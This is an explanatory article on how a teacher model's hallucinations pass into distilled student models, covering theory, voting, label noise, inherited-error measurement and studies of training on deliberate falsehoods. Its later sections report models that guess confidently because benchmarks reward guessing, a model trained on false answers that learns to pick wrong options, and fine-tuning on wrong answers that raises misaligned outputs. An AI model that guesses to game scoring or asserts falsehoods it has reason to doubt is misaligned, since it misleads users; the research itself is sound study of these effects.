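# Teacher hallucinations in distillation and their effect on student factuality

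## What are distillation and hallucination?

Distillation is training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model to do some of what a large, expensive one does. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes other uses, such as merging several specialist models into one.

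A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Teachers hallucinate like any other language model, and the training procedure has no built-in check on what they write. If the teacher gives a false date, training pushes the student toward that date just as it would toward a true one.

### From next-token prediction to distillation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the prefix), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. It repeats this until the answer is complete, so an early wrong token stays in the prefix for every later prediction.

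Ordinary training uses the same set-up. The training program gives the model a prefix from existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model to make that token more likely. The procedure is the same whether or not the text is true.

In distillation, a student model trains on targets produced by a teacher model. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes complete answers to a set of prompts, and the student trains on these answers as if they were ordinary text. Developers use this form because it needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps its output probabilities private.

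In probability matching, the student trains to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible token at each position. KL divergence is the usual measure of the gap between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Developers use this form because the full set of probabilities carries more information than a single chosen token, including which alternatives were nearly as likely and which were very unlikely.

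In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the target at each token. Developers use this form because a deployed student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and training on a fixed set of teacher answers gives it no practice at that. If the student makes a wrong step halfway through a math solution, for example, the teacher's own solution can't show it how to continue, because that solution doesn't contain the wrong step. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a wrong step, since its guidance is only as good as its knowledge at that prefix.

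On-policy distillation and probability matching overlap. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the prefixes it is trained on, and many on-policy methods then train it to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token.

### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

Researchers define hallucination more or less broadly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, include any fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or inconsistent with its context. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, focus mainly on plausible falsehoods. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the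 correct date is in autumn.

The wider definition covers failures of factuality, which is agreement with the world, and failures of faithfulness, which is agreement with a source text the user has supplied, such as an article to summarize. An output can fail at one without failing at the other. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to summarize a pupil's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. The model's summary describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, which is factual but unfaithful. A faithful summary would have repeated the essay's false claim. The correction makes the summary a bad one, because anyone who reads it to grade the essay won't find out about the mistake.

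Li and colleagues then measured how often models silently correct a source text. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced some of the names with wrong but plausible ones (Bohr for Einstein, say), and had models from OpenAI and Meta summarize the texts, rephrase them and answer questions about them. Silent correction was rare in some settings, but larger models did it more often, and adding a simple instruction cut the rate by about half. The teacher in distillation is usually larger than the student, so a teacher that writes summaries for a training set may silently correct more often than the student would have on its own.

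A question that a model has to answer from memory comes with no source text, so there only factuality is at stake.

### Why teachers hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Some of that text follows patterns, such as the rules of spelling, and models seldom misspell words. But a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or career, so a model that has never seen the date has 365 options and no way to narrow them down.

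They turn this into a bound by comparing writing with an easier job, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements come from training text (assumed to be free of errors) and half are random errors. The model sorts by its own probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid"), then the rate at which the same model writes errors satisfies

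$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The fraction is tiny for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to push $\delta$ toward zero. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, at a rate that depends on how often it missorts them.

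Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model should get Einstein's birthday right because it appears in so many places, but it may get a date wrong if that date appears only in a single obituary.

The bound holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. Real text contains errors, which models copy, so real rates should be higher. When Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to questions and answers, they assume the training data is a set of valid dialogues and mention distillation as an example. A teacher that hallucinates breaks that assumption, which should lead to more errors in the student.

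Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that used a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated and a poor model of language.

Developers try to teach abstention in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, but models still guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are graded. Most award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A model that is 20% sure of a birth year can expect 0.2 points from a guess and nothing from abstaining, so guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit under a rubric that may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains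 a hallucination. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, and the same 20% guess has an expected score of −7.

The arithmetic is indisputable, but it is harder to know how much developers tune their models to score well on leaderboards. The paper argues from incentives and offers no experiment on this point. Its argument seems plausible as at least part of the explanation.

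Models can also hallucinate when they have the relevant knowledge. Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and had models choose between the two. In one version of the test, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Many of the errors came from models that got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues suggest that a familiar association can outweigh the detail that matters. For example, a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still produce the answer "Einstein". A teacher can therefore pass on to its student a falsehood that it would have avoided if the question had been worded differently.

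Leading models still hallucinate a good deal. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy the company had measured up to then, so it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly.

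Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, got 65.4% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. As a teacher on this material, the newer model would write more true targets than Fable 5 but also slightly more false ones. A developer who chose a teacher by accuracy alone would miss the increase in false targets. A leading model can guess much less often. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

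### One wrong birth year

Suppose a developer wants a small model that can answer questions about the history of engineering, and collects thousands of questions for a teacher model to answer. One question is when the bridge engineer Tomas Wrede was born. Wrede is fictional, but in this example he was born in 1871, and that year appeared once in the teacher's training text, in an obituary.

The teacher spreads its probability over a dozen nearby years, with 22% on 1874 and 18% on 1871 (treating a year as a single token, for simplicity). A good answer would be "I don't know", or perhaps "around 1870", but the teacher writes "1874" with no sign of doubt, just as it would give Einstein's year.

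The question and answer then enter the training set as a pair. The developer may filter for length, format and duplicates, but the answer 1874 passes all of these filters, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess.

The student then trains on the pair. In sequence-level distillation, the target is only 1874, so the teacher's uncertainty is lost. In probability matching, the student learns from the teacher's full distribution, in which 1874 is still the most likely year but 1871 has a probability of 18%. In on-policy distillation, the student first generates its own year, perhaps 1880, and training then moves its probabilities at that position toward the same distribution.

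Finally, a judge grades the student. The judge is often another language model, which receives the question, the student's answer and sometimes a reference answer that the developer trusts. If the reference answer is "1871", the judge can easily compare the student's answer with it. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, and if it is the teacher or a closely related model, it may well accept 1874 as correct.

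The student may have learned one false date from the pair, a broader habit of naming a year whenever a question calls for one, or almost nothing, since one example among thousands has little effect. The judge may also miss the error. If it has the same error as the teacher, it would give the student full marks for answering 1874 and mark it down for answering 1871.

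## What kind of noise is a hallucinated answer?

Suppose the developer asks the teacher the Wrede question ten times. The answers might be 1874 twice, 1871 twice and six other years once each. If the developer asks ten times about a different engineer, the teacher might give the same false year every time. Nobody could tell these errors apart in a training set with one answer per question, but they behave very differently once the developer combines several answers to each question.

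Sampling noise is error that varies from one teacher answer to the next and shrinks when several answers are combined. Systematic error is a false answer that the teacher gives consistently, so combining answers doesn't remove it.

### What averaging removes

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, derive the difference exactly for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Their teacher makes a prediction for each input, such as the price of a house, and adds random noise to it. The student fits its own weights to these noisy predictions by least squares. Its expected squared error against the true values is

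$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_i^\top\theta_T-z_i^\top\theta^*\big)^2}_{\text{teacher's bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma_T^2\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} z_i}_{\text{teacher's variance}\,\times\,\text{data factor}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sigma_\eta^2}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

where $\theta_T$ and $\theta^*$ are the teacher's weights and the true weights, $X$ holds the training inputs and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the test inputs.

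The bias term measures how far the teacher's predictions are from the truth, apart from random noise. If a teacher overvalues every riverside house by $20,000, the student learns to do the same. The variance term is the teacher's noise variance, $\sigma_T^2$, times a factor that depends only on the inputs. When the test inputs match the training inputs, this factor is the number of weights divided by the number of examples. With 13 weights and 400 houses, it is about 0.03, so most of the teacher's noise cancels out during training. The irreducible noise is scatter in the true prices that no model could predict.

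If the teacher answers each question $k$ times and the student trains on the mean, $\sigma_T^2$ becomes $\sigma_T^2/k$ and the other two terms do not change. Cui and Pei also prove that this mean is the best unbiased estimate of the teacher's noise-free prediction, but that prediction may still be wrong.

The house-price example is too favorable to the student in one respect, because every house in the training set helps to fit the same few weights. A birth year is more like a separate weight with a single training example, which makes the data factor 1. Suppose the teacher's answers for Wrede average 1874, three years too late, with a standard deviation of three years. The expected squared error of one answer is 9 from bias plus 9 from variance, or 18. Averaging three answers reduces it to 12 and averaging nine reduces it to 10, but averaging more answers can't bring it below 9.

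Cui and Pei tested the theory on Boston house prices by training 1,000 students at each level of teacher noise. Disagreement between students grew roughly in proportion to the teacher's noise variance for linear regression and faster for small neural networks. Using just two teacher answers per house instead of one helped a lot.

They also propose variance-weighting, which mixes the teacher's average answer with the student's own and gives more weight to whichever varies less:

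$$w_T=\frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2+1/\sigma_S^2}$$

Here $w_T$ is the teacher's weight and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the student's answers. With a teacher variance of 1 and a student variance of 4, the teacher gets 80% of the weight. This weighting minimizes the variance of the mixture, but a teacher that gives the same false answer every time has zero variance, so it gets all the weight.

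### Voting on answers that aren't numbers

Nobody can average "Paris" and "Lyon", so for most factual questions the natural way to combine answers is a majority vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a question that has only two possible answers and a model that picks the true one 60% of the time. With five samples, the probability that at least three are right is

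$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.6^{i}\,0.4^{5-i}=0.346+0.259+0.078\approx 0.68$$

So the vote raises the share of true targets from 60% to 68%, and with 25 samples it would reach about 85%.

If the teacher gives the same false answer 90% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is false 99% of the time. Voting therefore cuts the share of these questions with a true target from one in ten to fewer than one in a hundred. This is worse than averaging in regression, which leaves the bias unchanged. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the general rule for one true answer and one false one. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the true answer gets more votes goes to 1 if the model is more likely to give it than the false one, and to 0 if the model is less likely to.

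Most questions have more than two possible answers, which helps because wrong votes can split. An answer with only 20% of the votes wins if every other vote goes to a different answer. In Wrede's case, though, 1874 has 22% and the true year, 1871, has 18%. With a handful of samples, the winner is nearly a matter of luck, but more sampling makes the false year more likely to win, and at about 670 samples 1874 leads 1871 with 95% probability.

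Wrede's birth year therefore doesn't fit neatly under either definition. The teacher's answers vary, which looks like sampling noise, but combining them doesn't produce the correct year because the teacher is mostly guessing.

Voting can also do harm on real questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested it with small Qwen and Llama models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions for one model family and 65.7% for the other. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

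### How much of the error is systematic?

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

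As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. A developer who moves to a larger teacher can therefore expect fewer false targets overall, but resampling will fix a smaller share of those that remain. The counts depend on the sampling settings. Tan and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens, and some of the errors they counted as self-consistent would probably vary at a higher temperature.

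A second teacher may help more than further samples from the same one. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same errors consistently. (How often models share false beliefs also matters for the choice of a judge.)

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) varied the prompt instead of resampling the answer. One example is a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. On a benchmark that tested only one order, the two models would have made the same mistake.

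The mix of errors depended heavily on the subject. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, persisted whatever the prompt, while many more changed with the prompt on Med-HALT, a medical benchmark. The mix also depended on the model. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, but reordering the options changed Llama2's answer on 61% of questions and Llama3's on only 31%. These are old models and multiple-choice tests, so the percentages won't carry over to a current teacher that writes free text. The comparison does show that a teacher's accuracy is a weak predictor of which kind of noise it will put into a training set.

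In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded trivia questions and changed the instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. Of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B first got wrong, the models answered 62% correctly under at least one variation and never answered 36% correctly.

The 62% sounds encouraging, but coming right once is a low bar. For the typical question in this group, only 17% of Gemma's answers and 13% of Llama's were right across 30 rewordings, so a vote would often still pick a false answer. Nor can the 36% stand in for systematic error, since a model can miss the truth every time and give a different falsehood each time. (Kim and colleagues call these never-right answers "confabulations". Other researchers use that word for random errors, which is nearly the reverse.)

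### Why hallucinations aren't ordinary label noise

Researchers have studied training on wrong labels for years, mostly with classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed classes. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) describes the usual assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class but not on the particular example. Under this assumption, annotators labeling animal photos would be no more likely to mistake a cat for a dog in a blurred photo than in a sharp one.

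Noise can be fairly harmless under assumptions like this. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) cites earlier claims that deep networks tolerate independent random label noise without any special method, though it argues that the harm depends on the problem. The intuition is that wrong labels scatter, so a model with many similar examples can still learn the pattern that the right labels share.

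*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) found something similar with a language model as the labeler. GPT-4 labeled 1,250 texts for each of 14 classification tasks, and small BERT models trained on the labels. Dropping the roughly 250 texts per task on which GPT-4 was inconsistent lowered the students' average F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) by 0.004. The inconsistent labels seem not to have harmed the students, although dropping them also left the students less training data.

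Label noise often depends on the input, even in classification. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that many standard corrections assume that noise is independent of the input, but that a statistical test on Clothing1M, a popular real-world dataset, rejected this assumption.

Hallucinations are even further from the convenient case. They depend on the question, since a teacher that always gets Einstein's birthday right may get an obscure engineer's wrong every time. If Kalai and colleagues are right about facts that appear only once in the training text, hallucinations should also cluster on rare facts. Kim and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the never-right answers come from absent or poorly learned facts. If so, the errors fall where the student has the least protection. Thousands of cat photos can offset a few bad labels, but the training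 set may contain only one sentence about Wrede's birth.

Hallucinations are also plausible. A teacher that doesn't know Wrede's dates writes 1874 and not 1574. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors in a classification task. Llama-3-70B labeled the relationships between words in a standard dataset and got about half of them wrong. Its mistakes followed real similarities between the classes, and the pattern was similar across three language models. By contrast, the artificial noise that researchers usually add for experiments either spread evenly over the classes or followed a mechanical rule.

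Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether structure in the errors affects the model trained on them. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. He measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

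A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% against random errors but 49% against the consistent false rule, so it had no preference for the truth in the second case. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring about 55–57% and 50%. One false rule of a different design did lose to the truth, for reasons Krestnikov can't explain. When he made the consistent errors more common than the correct solutions, the models preferred the errors. With four false solutions for every correct one, they did so in 90% of pairs.

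These models weren't students in distillation, and most of them were tiny. A student might well be worse off. The training data for Krestnikov's models included a correct solution to every problem, while a student trained on one teacher answer per question may get only the false one.

### What a single answer hides

The teacher is very uncertain, giving 1874 a probability of only 22%. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If ten other years evenly split the 60% not assigned to 1874 or 1871, the teacher's entropy is about 3.4 bits. A student that learns the training pair perfectly has an entropy of zero.

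Cui and Pei prove a general version of this. If 100 students are each trained on one answer sampled from the teacher until they reproduce it every time, about 22 will always answer 1874 and about 18 will always answer 1871. The students' pooled answers have about as much entropy as the teacher's, but each student's own answers have none. The theorem states that if the pooled distribution has no more entropy than the teacher's, then the students' average entropy is also no higher than the teacher's. This follows because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

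The student loses the teacher's uncertainty by memorizing a single sampled answer, not because of sampling itself. Sampled answers appear in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, so a student that saw several hundred answers to the Wrede question would learn roughly the teacher's spread. It might even learn some general caution from one answer each to thousands of similar questions, if it didn't memorize them individually. If the developer always takes the teacher's most likely answer instead of sampling, the other years never appear in the training set.

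The wording of the answer also conceals doubt. When Kim and colleagues told the models they could say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of wrong answers for which the models never gave the correct answer and never expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%. In most of the cases that left this group, the models expressed doubt at least once. A developer who collects only plain answers therefore gets guesses with no sign that the model was unsure. Entropy-based filters are meant to recover this information from the teacher's probabilities.

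### A test on language models

Cui and Pei also ran a distillation experiment with language models. The teacher was GPT-2, which they had trained on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. The students were copies of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2.

With one teacher answer per question, the students' answers covered a narrower range than the teacher's, as the theorem predicts. But when they sampled ten answers per question, the distilled students' answers differed from one another more than those of a DistilGPT2 trained directly on the expert answers (0.678 against 0.505 on their scale). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares students with their teacher and not with other students, but it does suggest that distillation does more to a student than make it overconfident.

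Cui and Pei then gave the students three or five teacher answers per question. In the simplest version, the student trained on each answer as a separate example. The other versions used averaging and variance-weighting, although the paper doesn't explain how texts are averaged. To score the students, they converted each student answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured its cosine similarity to the embedding of the expert answer. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

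| Teacher answers | Method | Similarity to expert answer | Variance between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single answer | 0.319 | 0.015 |
| 3 | Separate examples | 0.346 | 0.016 |
| 3 | Averaging | 0.352 | 0.016 |
| 3 | Variance-weighting | 0.353 | 0.016 |
| 5 | Separate examples | 0.353 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Averaging | 0.365 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Variance-weighting | 0.365 | 0.017 |

Similarity rose from 0.319 with one answer to 0.365 with five averaged, and most of that gain came from using more answers. The variance between students rose slightly, although the regression theory predicts that it should fall in proportion to $1/k$. Cui and Pei also report a drop in "systematic noise", but they use the term for the extra variability of a distilled student compared with one trained directly on the expert answers. The term does not refer to false answers that a teacher gives consistently.

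The paper describes the higher similarity as a reduction in hallucination, which is more than the measure can support. "Wrede was born in 1874" and "Wrede was born in 1871" differ by only one word, so their embeddings are likely to be very close, while an honest "I don't know" would probably have low similarity to either. Nobody checked the students' answers for false claims. A student could gain the same 0.046 by writing more like a biomedical expert and still get just as many facts wrong.

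## What does a student learn from text containing its teacher's errors?

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced sequence-level distillation for machine translation, with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{y} q(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y$ runs over every possible answer, and $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that answer. The loss is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so the student that minimizes it gives every answer, including the wrong ones, the same probability as the teacher does.

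Nobody can sum over every possible text. Kim and Rush kept a single output per source sentence, found by beam search (which extends several of the most probable partial texts side by side), and trained the student on that output alone. A developer can also sample the answer. Either way, the loss for one teacher answer $\hat y$ becomes a sum over its tokens:

$$-\sum_{t}\log p(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

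Training most strongly adjusts the student's predictions for tokens to which it gave low probability, and in a fluent false sentence the false detail may well be one of them. For example, if the student gives "born" a probability of 90% in the sentence "Tomas Wrede was born in 1874", that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gives "1874" a probability of 5%, the year adds 3.0, almost thirty times as much.

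### Measuring inherited errors

If the student then answers 1874, it may have learned the year from the teacher, or it might have given that answer anyway. To tell which, a researcher needs a control, a second copy of the same student trained without that teacher.

Let $F$ be the set of questions that the teacher answers falsely, $a_T(x)$ the teacher's false answer to question $x$, and $s(x)$ and $c(x)$ the answers of the student and the control. The inherited-error rate is

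$$I=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(x)=a_T(x)]-\mathbf{1}[c(x)=a_T(x)]\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the teacher errs on 200 questions, the student repeats 110 of those false answers and the control gives 50 of them. The student inherited 60, or 30%. Without the control, the figure would have been 55%. (The 60 is a net number. The student might have picked up 70 false answers and lost 10 that the control still gives.)

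The control matters because language models share many errors even when neither was trained on the other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, where random choice would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

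These rates cover only the questions that both models get wrong. If a control model misses 60% of the questions the teacher misses, and gives the teacher's answer on 60% of those, it repeats 36% of the teacher's false answers without having seen any of them. *EchoDistill* (2026) reports that an audio language model gave its teacher's answer in 34% of the cases where the teacher was wrong. We can't tell from that number alone whether the student learned any of those answers from its teacher.

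A control trained on true answers to similar but different questions seems to fit the definition better than the two alternatives. The original student, before distillation, is a poor control because distillation also teaches a model the answer format and perhaps a habit of answering where it would have abstained. A control trained on true answers to the same questions has seen Wrede's correct birth year, 1871, so it will say 1874 less often than a student that was never trained on this teacher's answers, and the measure will be too high.

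Another option is to plant an error that no control would make. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a teacher trained to sometimes write a product code that appears in none of its inputs. Any student that writes the code must have got it from the teacher, so the rate at which the student writes it is the rate of inherited error. The drawback is that a planted code is very unlike a plausible factual error, such as a wrong birth year.

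Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, studied the mistakes that students share with their teachers, using small particle-physics classifiers that decide whether a spray of particles came from a top quark. They distilled each of six teachers into each of five students, and also trained each student without a teacher. The distilled students copied even mistakes that only their own teacher made, yet all 30 separated the two classes better than the same student trained without a teacher. A student can therefore benefit from a teacher whose errors it inherits. But these students learned from their teacher's probabilities and from the true labels, which a student trained only on its teacher's text doesn't have.

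### Training on deliberate falsehoods

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024), an early controlled study of false training text, varied the share of false answers and kept the rest of the data the same. Cho collected about 20,000 questions from nine datasets on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote an explanation of the correct answer and a false explanation of a randomly chosen wrong option. For programming questions, Cho used the answer to a different problem as the false answer. He then trained Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 models on five mixtures, each with a different share of false answers.

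These are the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Training data | LLaMA 1 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| 0% false | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% false | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| 50% false | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| 75% false | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| 100% false | 26.5% | 19.7% |

LLaMA 2 lost about 8 points as the false share of its training data rose from zero to three quarters, and almost 30 more as it rose from there to 100%. The damage on other benchmarks varied widely. LLaMA 2 trained entirely on false data scored 19 points lower than the cleanly trained version on a test of logical deduction, but less than one point lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a passage.

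The random choice of wrong options probably explains part of this curve. With four options and half the answers false, the true option is still the target 50% of the time and each wrong option about 17%. At 75% false, all four are equally common, so the targets carry no information about which is true. At 100%, they carry information again because the true option never appears, and this is the only level at which the rule "choose a wrong option" fits every example.

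LLaMA 2's final score suggests that it learned something like this rule. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. LLaMA 2 scored 19.7% on roughly 14,000 questions, which is too far below 25% to be chance. To score that low, a model normally has to identify some of the correct answers and avoid them.

A rough estimate of how far the corrupted model followed the rule assumes that a model knows some answers and guesses the rest. The cleanly trained LLaMA 2 scored 57.5%, which would mean it knew about 43% of the answers. If it avoided all of those and guessed on the remaining questions, it would score about 14%. The corrupted model scored roughly halfway between 14% and pure guessing. LLaMA 1, which knew less to begin with, fell only to about chance.

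A score below 25% could also mean that the model sometimes failed to give a valid option, but Cho's examples suggest otherwise. When asked which planet humans live on, the corrupted LLaMA 2 chose the Sun and explained that it is the largest object in the solar system. Cho describes this as learning to lie and calls the false answers intentional. I put no weight on the word "intentional", because a learned rule for choosing options would produce the same behavior.

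Cho then retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the clean data. Its scores on most benchmarks recovered a good deal, but it didn't reach the level of a model trained on clean data from the start. The recovery also fits the idea that most of the model's knowledge had survived.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found more direct evidence of surviving knowledge in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. They trained it on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the trained model wrote freely, its answers to new questions were about as wrong as its training data. When they compared the probabilities it gave to listed options, it still preferred the true answer. (A probe of the model's internal activations gave a more mixed result, with the trained falsehoods becoming harder to distinguish from the truth.)

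The training also affected behavior unrelated to the questions. With math training, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated test questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The effect was stronger the less the original model treated the answers it was trained on as true.

Natural hallucinations differ in this respect. A student that has never seen Wrede's birth year can't learn to avoid the true answer, because it doesn't know which year that is. And because most of the answers in the training data are true, a rule of answering falsely would fit the data badly.

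A second experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues supports this distinction. They took 12 recent facts that the model knew and taught it a false version of each in two ways. One dataset was written by a model told to assert the falsehood, and the other described a world in which it was true. The second dataset led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model came to believe the falsehood more deeply. If the pattern carries over to distillation, a hallucination that the student has no reason to doubt should do little damage to its general behavior, but the student may firmly believe it.

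### Smaller doses and natural errors

The lowest share of errors Cho tested, 25%, is high for a real training set. *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (2026) found wrong final answers in 5.0% of the teacher-written data for one set of math problems and 11.7% for another. The share could be much higher for obscure facts, because leading models still often guess.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested smaller shares of incorrect data on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained it on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then leveled off.

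The paper is inconsistent about the effect of small amounts of incorrect data. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance, but the results section describes the effect of the same amount as insignificant. This may be partly because the "100% correct" point on the graphs is the original GPT-4o, which had no extra training. A gap between that point and 90% correct could come from the wrong examples or from the fine-tuning itself, so the general shape of the curve seems more trustworthy than any threshold.

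The curve has a similar shape when the teacher's answers are badly written but not false. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a defense that corrupts the style of a teacher's answers to make the teacher harder for rivals to distill. Students' math accuracy stayed about the same when up to half of the answers were corrupted, and fell markedly when 75% or more were. Part of the tolerance in these curves may therefore have little to do with whether the answers are true, because a student can often learn a general skill from the good examples that remain.

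A teacher's natural errors in math do surprisingly little harm to its students. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. They trained some students only on the 22,222 correct solutions and others only on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On math benchmarks, the students trained on incorrect solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones.

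Yu and colleagues also tested students on the training problems themselves. A 4-billion-parameter student solved about 13% of them before training and 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions, compared with 36.4% for one trained on correct solutions. If students mostly memorized the final answers, training on incorrect solutions should have lowered the score.

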